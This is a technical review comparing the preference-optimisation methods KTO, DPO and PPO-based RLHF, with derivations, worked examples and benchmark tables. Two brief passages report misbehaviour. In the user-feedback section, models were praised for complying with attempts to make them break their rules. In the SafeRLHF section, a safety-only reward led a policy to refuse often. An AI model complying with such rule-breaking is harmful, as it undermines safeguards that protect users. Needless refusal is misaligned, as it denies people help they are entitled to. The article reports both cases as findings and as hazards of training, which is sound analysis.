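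$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad,} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. Subtracting the value from the weight just stops the loss from going below zero. The logistic curve treats gains and losses symmetrically, so any loss aversion must come from unequal weights, and both are 1 by default.

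In the DPO example, the good response has a log-ratio of +5 and the bad one has a log-ratio of −15. If beta is 0.1, both weights are 1 and the reference point is 2, the good response is 3 above the reference point, so its value is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and its loss is 0.426. The bad response is 17 below the reference point, which is where a bad response should be, so its value is $\sigma(1.7) = 0.846$ and its loss is 0.154. Each response's loss would be the same if the other response were missing from the data or belonged to a different prompt, as long as the reference point didn't change.

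### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, which is the slow part of RLHF. KTO reuses the responses already in the batch instead. It puts the first prompt with the second example's response, the second prompt with the third's, and so on round to the first. Then it averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

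$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1.$$

For example, mismatched log-ratios of 4, −1 and 3 average to 2, the reference point used above. The matched responses would give a poor estimate, because people have often picked them as clear cases of good or bad, and their log-ratios are unusually large. The estimate requires one extra pass through the network.

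The estimate is rough because it uses replies to other questions rather than samples from the policy, and the cut-off at zero biases it upward. Ethayarajh and colleagues respond that people's sense of what is normal is also biased, towards responses they have recently judged, but this analogy gives no reason to think the two biases are alike. The issue disappears in a common case, where the developer has already fine-tuned the model on the same good examples. The estimate then soon approaches zero, so the developer can set it to zero.

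The reference point is supposed to stop the policy from improving its score through blunt changes. If training raises the good response from +5 to +8 but also makes the policy drift so that $z_0$ goes from 2 to 5, the response is still 3 above the reference point and its value is still 0.574. To do better, the policy has to learn what distinguishes good responses. But training doesn't send gradients through $z_0$, so in any single step the reference point only affects how much each example counts, and the pressure against blunt changes builds up over many steps.

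### Why extreme examples stop counting

For one example, with $z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with a minus sign for good responses, whose probability therefore rises, and a plus sign for bad ones. The product $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ decides how much the example counts. It peaks at 0.25 when the response is exactly at the reference point and shrinks towards zero on both sides. The table keeps beta at 0.1, the weights at 1 and the reference point at 2.

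| Label | Log-ratio | Distance from reference point | Value | Loss | $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +5 | +3 | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.244 |
| Bad | −15 | −17 | 0.846 | 0.154 | 0.131 |
| Bad | +5 | +3 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.244 |
| Good | −15 | −17 | 0.154 | 0.846 | 0.131 |
| Good | −100 | −102 | 0.00004 | 1.000 | 0.00004 |

KTO and DPO differ in the last row, where the policy scores a response very low even though somebody marked it as good. KTO's loss is near its maximum, yet the example has almost no effect on training. In DPO, the weight on a pair instead grows towards 1 as the policy ranks the pair more wrongly.

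Proposition 4.1 in the KTO paper gives the general result that a response's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as its log-ratio moves towards plus or minus infinity relative to the reference point. The revised version adds the condition that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded.

Ethayarajh and colleagues think this can be useful. Real feedback contains many mistakes, and a "good" response that the policy strongly disfavours may have been mislabelled. KTO ignores such examples instead of fitting the policy to them. However, it can't distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled but difficult ones, so it may also ignore examples that the policy needs to learn from. The paper calls this a risk of underfitting and recommends a lower beta and more passes through the data. In the last row of the table, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the example's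 gradient about 500 times larger.

Others prefer to keep the difficult examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a rival method for the same data, binary classifier optimisation, which trains the policy's implicit reward to classify responses as good or bad with the usual cross-entropy loss. This loss is provably an upper bound on DPO's and, according to the paper, gives informative gradients across all the examples. Its curve is $\log\sigma$, as in DPO, so the gradient does not vanish on responses that the policy gets badly wrong. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO with that curve, it did much worse than the standard version.

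### What preferences leave undetermined

Theorem 4.2 gives another reason why KTO might do better than DPO on the same data. The DPO paper showed that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the best policy nor the preferences that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding the constant does change how much people value the responses, if the value function is logistic and the reference point stays fixed.

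The rewards (1, 0) and (11, 10) from the DPO example are equivalent in this sense. But with beta at 0.1 and a reference point of zero, the values are 0.52 and 0.50 in the first case and 0.75 and 0.73 in the second. The user finds both replies mediocre in the first case and good in the second. Comparing the replies can't distinguish the two cases, so a method can fit preferences perfectly without capturing how satisfied users are. Separate ratings of each reply might distinguish them.

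The assumption about the reference point carries much of the weight here. In the paper's own definition of a HALO, the reference point is an average reward, which would normally rise by the same constant and cancel it out. And because both sets of rewards have the same best policy, the theorem doesn't imply that a policy fitted to preferences writes worse responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues claim only that it may help explain why people preferred KTO to DPO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did. (A third result, on contradictory labels, bears on whose preferences win when people disagree.)

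### The experiments, from 1 to 30 billion parameters

The main comparison used the same seven models and the same mix of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the ones that SFT would have used as targets. When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the four Pythia models showed no significant difference. For the two larger Llama models, KTO without SFT was about as good as KTO after SFT, which was true of no other method tested. Models trained with DPO without SFT tended to produce rambling responses.

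The most striking numbers come from a smaller set-up, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, for one pass on UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic preferences. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, BBH of difficult reasoning tasks and TyDi QA of questions in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures a win rate, with a model as the judge.

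| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BBH | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's curve, $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

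On GSM8K, KTO scored 53.5 and DPO scored 40.0, a big gap for a change of loss function. But DPO barely improved on SFT in this test, so it was a weak baseline. KTO also lost five points on TyDi QA, a result that appears in an appendix but not in the paper's main table.

The bottom rows show which parts of KTO matter. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the score on GSM8K by 4.0 points and on BBH by 3.6. Replacing the logistic function with DPO's $\log\sigma$ lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4 points and brought KTO's scores close to DPO's in all four columns, even though KTO was still training on single responses and using its own reference point. So on this dataset nearly all of KTO's advantage seems to come from the shape of the curve, and hardly any from training without pairs. This fits the argument about noise, since the main effect of switching to $\log\sigma$ is that badly misjudged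 examples influence training again. With a straight line, which gives every example equal weight throughout training, the model's performance on BBH collapsed. These results come from one model and one dataset, with one score per cell and no error bars, so I would trust only the large gaps.

Work on images supports the same conclusion. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues adapted KTO to the image generator Stable Diffusion and trained the model on about 240,000 liked and 690,000 disliked images. Of the three utility functions they tried, the S-shaped logistic function worked better than a concave one like DPO's or a convex one.

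KTO might still have benefited from data that began as pairs, since every good example had a bad counterpart in the set. In one of two checks for this, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, and kept only one response to each prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points each way, so KTO with one response per prompt was level with DPO or slightly ahead, despite training on much less data.

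Ethayarajh and colleagues also threw away up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, leaving ten bad examples for every good one. To compensate, they raised the weight on good examples to 13.33. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs. The model seems to learn a good deal from the bad examples. When the researchers ran KTO on good examples alone with a small beta, the results were much like those of SFT.

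Human judges saw a larger difference between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. Paid annotators compared the OpenAssistant models' responses with the SFT targets, 214 times for each method. They preferred KTO's response 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%. That difference is statistically significant, while GPT-4's gap of about five points is not. The annotators skipped questions that needed special expertise, such as programming, so the result applies to general conversation.

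### When its authors would choose DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for some kinds of feedback and DPO for others. If the feedback marks single outputs as good or bad, they call KTO the natural choice, especially when there are many more of one than the other. If it consists of preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, they expect DPO to work better, because KTO may underfit. They expect KTO to do better once the pairs are noisy or contradictory enough. They think most public preference datasets are noisy because many people with different tastes contributed to them, and that this is why KTO did so well in their tests.

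This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the paper gives no threshold for "enough" noise and developers seldom know how many of their labels are wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a value function that describes how people gamble with money, and they say it is almost certainly different from the way people judge text. The case for KTO therefore rests on its results and on how its gradient behaves, and it would hold even if prospect theory described readers poorly.

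### Unpaired labels in practice

The most direct test of KTO's promise is to train on feedback that users give without being asked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find praise and complaints in two large collections of real chats, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on them with KTO. Mistral-7B improved from 3.09 to as much as 5.08 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a short set of hand-written questions. Vicuna-7B hardly changed on MT-Bench, and its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and 24.3 with the other.

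The labels were partly to blame, because GPT-4o-mini sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither with only 55% accuracy on fully annotated conversations. The praise was also sometimes misleading. In one collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users praised it for complying. Training on that praise with KTO would have made the model comply more often, so abundant feedback is an advantage only if someone checks what users are approving of.

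Labels from automatic tests avoid that difficulty. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits programs into functions and tests each function as well as the whole program. A program can fail because of one faulty function, and ordinary KTO then makes the correct functions less likely too. The paper's version adds a separate KTO loss for each function. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12.8% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark, compared with 11.5% for both plain KTO and DPO. The gain is small, but the labels clearly identified real faults. Replacing the functions marked as bad repaired 75% of failing programs, compared with 33% when the functions were chosen at random. When a language model labelled the functions instead, it marked nearly half of the working ones as faulty, and the trained model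 got worse.

Pairs are hard to build in some settings. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) gives the example of Werewolf, a game in which players have different secret roles, and counts KTO's single labels as an advantage there. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) labelled a model's reasoning as good if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as bad if it did the reverse. Under that rule, no question could supply both a good and a bad example, and the final data had 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad ones. Plain KTO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 34.1% to 35.5%, but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 29.9% to 29.2%. A variant that gave more weight to distinctive steps in the reasoning raised the accuracy of both models.

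The best recent comparison with DPO involves search agents, which look for obscure facts on the web over dozens of steps. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) marked whole searches as good or bad for KTO, and paired good searches with failed ones from the same pool for DPO. On 200 questions from the benchmark BrowseComp, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after SFT, 57.0% after KTO and 49.5% after DPO. At 27 billion parameters, the scores were 65.0%, 66.5% and 63.5%. KTO beat DPO at both sizes, but by only six questions at the larger one, and the two methods were trained on data in different forms. KTO also made the agents run out of time more often. At the smaller size, timeouts rose from 9.5% to 20.0% of searches, even though they were among the failures marked as bad. Chen and colleagues then trained the larger model online, on fresh searches of its own. This cut timeouts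 to 4.5% and raised its score on the same questions by nine points, compared with 1.5 points for KTO.

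## The case for keeping RLHF: a separate reward model and fresh samples

Defenders of RLHF would expect the larger search agent to gain more from fresh searches than from KTO. A reward model can score new responses that nobody has labelled, and a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples keeps the policy close to the reference model even where there are no data. Learning to judge responses may also be easier than learning to write them.

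### Scoring responses that nobody has labelled

Once developers have a reward model, they can continue RLHF on as many unlabelled prompts as they can find. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) assembled 1.25 million prompts with reference answers, without human annotators, and trained policies on them with PPO.

The extra prompts can help a lot if they match the task. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, on mathematical questions from GSM8K's training set. Reward models with 70 billion parameters scored the answers. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% to as much as 62%. PPO on three times as many general prompts reached 58% at best, so the targeted questions added about four points.

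With a weaker reward model, which had 13 billion parameters and was trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse using mathematical prompts than using UltraFeedback's own. When Ivison and colleagues mixed mathematical and coding prompts into the general set, the average score over all their benchmarks fell slightly with each of the four reward models they tried. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) nearly tripled the training data for summarisation by adding unlabelled prompts, and the win rate barely changed. All the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original labels, so new prompts help when it already scores that kind of response accurately and the policy hasn't yet learned to produce the responses it scores highly.

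### A penalty where there are no data

DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of any other response. RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy during training, so if an odd response becomes likely, it is soon sampled and penalised.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has three possible responses. The dataset contains a single pair, in which the labeller preferred response 1 to response 2.

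| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the policy's probabilities of responses 1 and 2. The reference model gives both the same probability, so it cancels out, and DPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

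The loss falls to zero as $b$ does, whether $a$ is 1 or 0.1. If $a$ is 0.1, the remaining 90% of the probability can go to response 3, which isn't in the data. PPO can't produce that policy, because the reference model gives response 3 zero probability and the KL penalty would be infinite. Xu and colleagues use the example to complete the proof of their Theorem 4.1. They show that every policy RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimises DPO's loss, but RLHF can't reach every policy that minimises it. DPO would therefore share RLHF's tendency to exploit errors in the reward and have weaknesses of its own.

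This example depends heavily on the zero in the first row. The DPO paper assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability, and real language models do, although it may be tiny. Suppose response 3 starts at 1% and the other two at 49.5% each. Any policy that gives every response some probability is then the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, so RLHF can reach it too, provided the reward model can represent that reward. A reward model fitted to the single pair might give response 3 any score. With beta at 0.1, if that score were 0.61 above response 1's, PPO's best policy would give response 3 a probability of about 90%. PPO's protection therefore depends on the reward model being roughly right about unseen responses, as well as on the penalty.

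The theorem also describes where DPO's loss is lowest, but training may not lead there. Take the simplest policy, with one adjustable score per response and a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of responses 1 and 2, so gradient descent raises one, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the score of response 3 unchanged. Starting from the reference model in the table, the probability of response 3 stays at zero and DPO moves towards the same policy as PPO. If response 3 starts at 1%, its probability shrinks from the first step. That probability can grow slightly at first if the reference model strongly favours the wrong response. From starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it peaks at 0.15 and then falls. DPO's loss allows the policy with 90% on response 3, but gradient descent on this simple policy doesn't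 reach it.

Real networks share their weights between responses, so training on one response changes others. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts, eight possible responses, and preferences that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO still gave them low probability. Xu and colleagues credit the penalty for this. So the problem is real, but it was much milder in this test than in the table.

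Swamy and colleagues doubt that the penalty explains all of RLHF's advantage. They cite earlier experiments in which giving DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples narrowed the gap with online methods but didn't close it. They also note that SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, does well on several benchmarks.

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues observe that in practice RLHF, which trains a reward model first, keeps outperforming direct fitting. This is odd, because everything the developers know about people's preferences is in the labels. A reward model can lose some of that information but can't add to it, and neither can samples from the policy. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, chiefly exact optimisation and a reward model and policy that can express the same rewards.

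They argue that a model that judges responses well is often simpler than one that writes them well. In their maze example, checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy needs probabilities for each next token that reflect how good the possible endings are. DPO's implicit reward is calculated from these token probabilities, so DPO has to learn the harder task directly.

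The argument also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when the networks are large. A limited set of preference pairs may then be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning derives a policy from the reward model, which takes computation but no more labels. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if its search could be restricted to that smaller set, but they know of no practical way to do this except to train a reward model and optimise against it.

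They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used DPO's loss for both the offline and online versions, to rule out differences between optimisers. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human pairs, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed 10 to 12 points higher when they varied the amount of preference data. Other experiments separate fresh sampling from the choice of loss more fully. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

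If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which involve almost no planning, and online training added about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. To judge by that score, a reward model would need the information in the human summary, and a policy with that information could write the same summary. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

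Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A two-word summary leaves little room for any method to improve. A reward model that has never seen the human summary can't predict ROUGE-L well, so the online version may have failed just because its labels were poor. The experiments also cover only summarisation. Judging seems harder in mathematics. Ivison and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58% by replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, with little change on other tasks.

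Razin and colleagues dispute a closely related claim, that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately because they must also learn to write them. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one while its chance of producing a correct answer rises only by a fixed factor. With a reward margin of 1 and beta at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a chance that starts at one in a trillion trillion remains negligible. They then trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These cycles are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a conventional one, but it never generated a correct cycle.

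This weakens one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence, because the lower accuracy of implicit rewards on summaries could have another cause. It hardly helps the case for DPO, though, because a policy that recognises good answers but can't produce them is of little use as a language model. PPO might do no better on this task, since it can reinforce a correct cycle only after sampling one.

According to the theoretical analysis in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, RLHF, DPO or an online version of DPO can perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

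### Safety, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on real tasks. Their safety test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of expert comparisons that labels helpfulness and safety separately. They treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer response otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They scored the results with SafeRLHF's own evaluation models, which were not used in training. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with SafeRLHF.

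| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| ... and no pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| ... and no pairs with two safe responses either | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after more SFT, on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

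Plain DPO did badly on safety, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the starting model would write. Two remedies support their explanation. Extra SFT on safe responses from the dataset raised the share of safe responses by 16 percentage points. Iterative DPO, which samples new responses in each round and uses a reward model to label them, matched PPO on safety. Most of DPO's safety problem therefore came from the data, but most versions of DPO still gave less helpful answers than PPO.

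PPO was also sensitive to the data. Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses raised its helpfulness to 5.88 but lowered its share of safe responses to 92.6%. Also removing the pairs with two safe responses reduced helpfulness to −8.04, because the reward model then rewarded only safety and the policy often refused to answer.

In dialogue the differences were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the 170,000 comparisons that the DPO paper had used. A separate reward model scored PPO's replies 0.718 on average, iterative DPO's 0.678, DPO's 0.611 and the SFT model's 0.532. GPT-4 compared PPO's and DPO's replies to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties, a margin that could easily be chance. Human judges preferred PPO's replies by 45 to 29, which is somewhat stronger evidence. They preferred PPO's to iterative DPO's by only 38 to 33.

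The differences between methods are largest in competitive programming. On CodeContests, a model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and up to ten that pass the public tests are then run on hidden tests. The 10@1k score is the share of problems solved this way. Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, scored 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0% after DPO. The previous best was 16.4%, by DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. On APPS, an easier set of problems, PPO raised the same model's success rate within five attempts from 38.6% to 44.4% on introductory problems and from 3.9% to 9.1% on competition problems, while iterative DPO lowered both rates.

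PPO itself raised the CodeContests score from 15.2% to 22.4%. The comparison with AlphaCode doesn't isolate PPO's effect, because AlphaCode is a different model. The code experiments used no learned reward model; a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The results therefore support reinforcement learning on fresh samples, but they don't show whether a reward model trained on human judgements is worth having. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, PPO finished slightly below SFT at every level of difficulty, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that PPO beat the other methods in all cases.

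The score of 0% may reflect a failed training run as much as a limit of DPO, because the model produced many meaningless snippets of code. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO but list one learning rate, $10^{-6}$. Ivison and colleagues compared several rates and chose half that one, and Swamy and colleagues used less than a third of it after finding that a low rate made DPO significantly better. Xu and colleagues also trained PPO for 16 passes through the programming problems but DPO for only one, because DPO's results were already getting worse.

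### The settings PPO needed

PPO worked in these experiments only after a lot of tuning. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version that used a batch size of 64, then added three changes one at a time. The table shows Code Llama 34B's success rates within five attempts on APPS and within 1,000 on CodeContests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
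|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common average and spread, so that a few extreme values don't dominate an update. The default large batch had 512 responses. The last change updates the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's weights, instead of keeping it frozen. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would hold the policy back on difficult tasks. But the change also loosens the restraint that was supposed to be one of PPO's strengths, since the policy can now drift a long way in small steps.

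Basic PPO cut the SFT model's score on introductory coding problems by more than half. On dialogue, it already scored 0.706, and the three changes together added only 0.012. A comparison that used basic PPO could therefore greatly understate how well PPO can do on code, even if it was fair on dialogue. This may explain some of DPO's early wins.

The right settings also vary between teams. Ivison and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and kept the reference model frozen. They started the value model from the reward model and gave a large negative reward to any response that hit the length limit. They made only one pass through the prompts, because further passes didn't help and sometimes made training collapse. When they raised the number of prompts per batch to 512 but still updated on 64 responses at a time, training was unstable until they recomputed the probabilities and value estimates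 for every update. Even with that fix, their average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

### What the extra work costs

DPO's defenders reply that needing this much tuning is itself a drawback, and that a team with a fixed budget may get a better model from the cheaper method. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open model of that name, has one of the few direct measurements. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of GPUs) and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used 14 times the computing time. PPO's average score was similar but slightly lower. The team hadn't tuned PPO for this comparison and thought more tuning might well have improved it, but they used DPO for most of their preference experiments because each run took less computing.

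Ivison and colleagues report that PPO spends over 95% of its time generating responses. They cut a run from 60 hours to 12 by using larger batches, but the resulting model scored 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO on the same data. The speed-up therefore eliminated most of PPO's gain over DPO.

GRPO also has to sample responses during training. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) ran DPO on a single H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, for an estimated 32.6 hours, and needed four H100s for each GRPO run. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning on eight H100s took around two days (about 380 GPU-hours) for a 4-billion-parameter model and five days (about 960 GPU-hours) for an 8-billion-parameter one.

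Tuning DPO thoroughly also takes a lot of compute. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 1,578 GPU-hours of DPO training for one 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset, more than a single run of that size in *Cost-Aware Learning*. Those hours went into a study of the settings themselves, and most developers would try far fewer. A fair comparison would include the failed and exploratory runs for both DPO and RLHF, which papers seldom report.

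Some researchers hope to get the benefits of online training in less time. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, accept that online methods can achieve better results. They changed DPO, KTO and GRPO so that the reference model is regularly updated to match the policy, and tokens whose probabilities have moved too far stop contributing to the update. Trained on fixed data, these versions matched their online counterparts and ran up to six times faster. But the data had to consist of responses to which the starting model already assigned fairly high probability, so the method doesn't solve DPO's problem with badly matched datasets.

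### From learned rewards to automatic checks

Xu and colleagues published their results in April 2024, and Ivison and colleagues published theirs in June. Both groups used PPO with models from the Llama 2 generation. GRPO had appeared only that February, and many developers have since moved to it or similar methods. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, compares each response with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt.

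The source of the reward has changed even more. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so developers can do without a learned reward model, as Xu and colleagues did for code. The Tülu 3 team used PPO mainly for such verifiable rewards. For free-form answers that no program can check, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs* considers rewarding reasoning that makes a known correct answer more likely.

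Automatic checks strengthen the case for fresh samples because they can score every new response reliably and with little effort. They also make a learned reward model less necessary, so the case for one now rests mainly on tasks such as conversation and advice, where human judgement is the only test. The argument that judging a response is easier than writing one applies to both reward models and automatic checks, but most clearly to the checks, because they don't have to be learned.

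Developers also combine the methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each job. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. The team then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, to produce the next version of the model.

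## Does DPO solve the same problem as RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from RLHF's own objective, so in theory the two methods have the same optimal policy. This equivalence depends on conditions that real training seldom meets. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each pair needs enough labels to show how often people prefer one response to the other. The pairs must also cover the responses the language model could write, and the language model must be able to represent the optimal policy.

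If a condition fails, DPO and RLHF may produce the same wrong policy or two different policies. A failure that affects both equally is no reason to choose one over the other.

### Preferences that no set of rewards can match

The Bradley-Terry condition matters least for the equivalence. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite set of rewards fits those choices best. Both methods fit the choices with the same logistic loss, so they arrive at the same best fit.

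Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when a compromise is unavoidable. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the log-odds are $f(y_1,y_2) = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards, so they must cancel out around any three responses:

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0.$$

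Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, so the log-odds are about 1 for each pair. The Bradley-Terry model then requires log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88%. If only 73% prefer A to C, no rewards can reproduce all three figures, even though the ranking is consistent. When all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards give 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

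Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can remove the error caused by limited capacity but not this one. The same limit applies to any reward model that gives each response a single score, so it affects classic RLHF as much as DPO.

### When every label points the same way

The proof of equivalence excludes cases in which the best-fitting rewards are infinite, and such cases are common. Take one pair, and let $h$ be the log-ratio of response 1 minus that of response 2. If a share $p$ of the labels favours response 1, DPO's average loss on the pair is

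$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 80% of the labels favour response 1 and beta is 1, the best $h$ is 1.39, so training should multiply the odds of response 1 by four. As the share approaches 100%, the best $h$ grows without limit. If the labels are unanimous, the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever beta is, so the KL penalty no longer affects it.

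Preferences often look unanimous when each pair has few labels. If 80% of people would choose response 1, a single label will always look unanimous, and three labels will all agree 52% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore expect DPO to overfit, especially because language models can produce so many different responses that most pairs occur only once.

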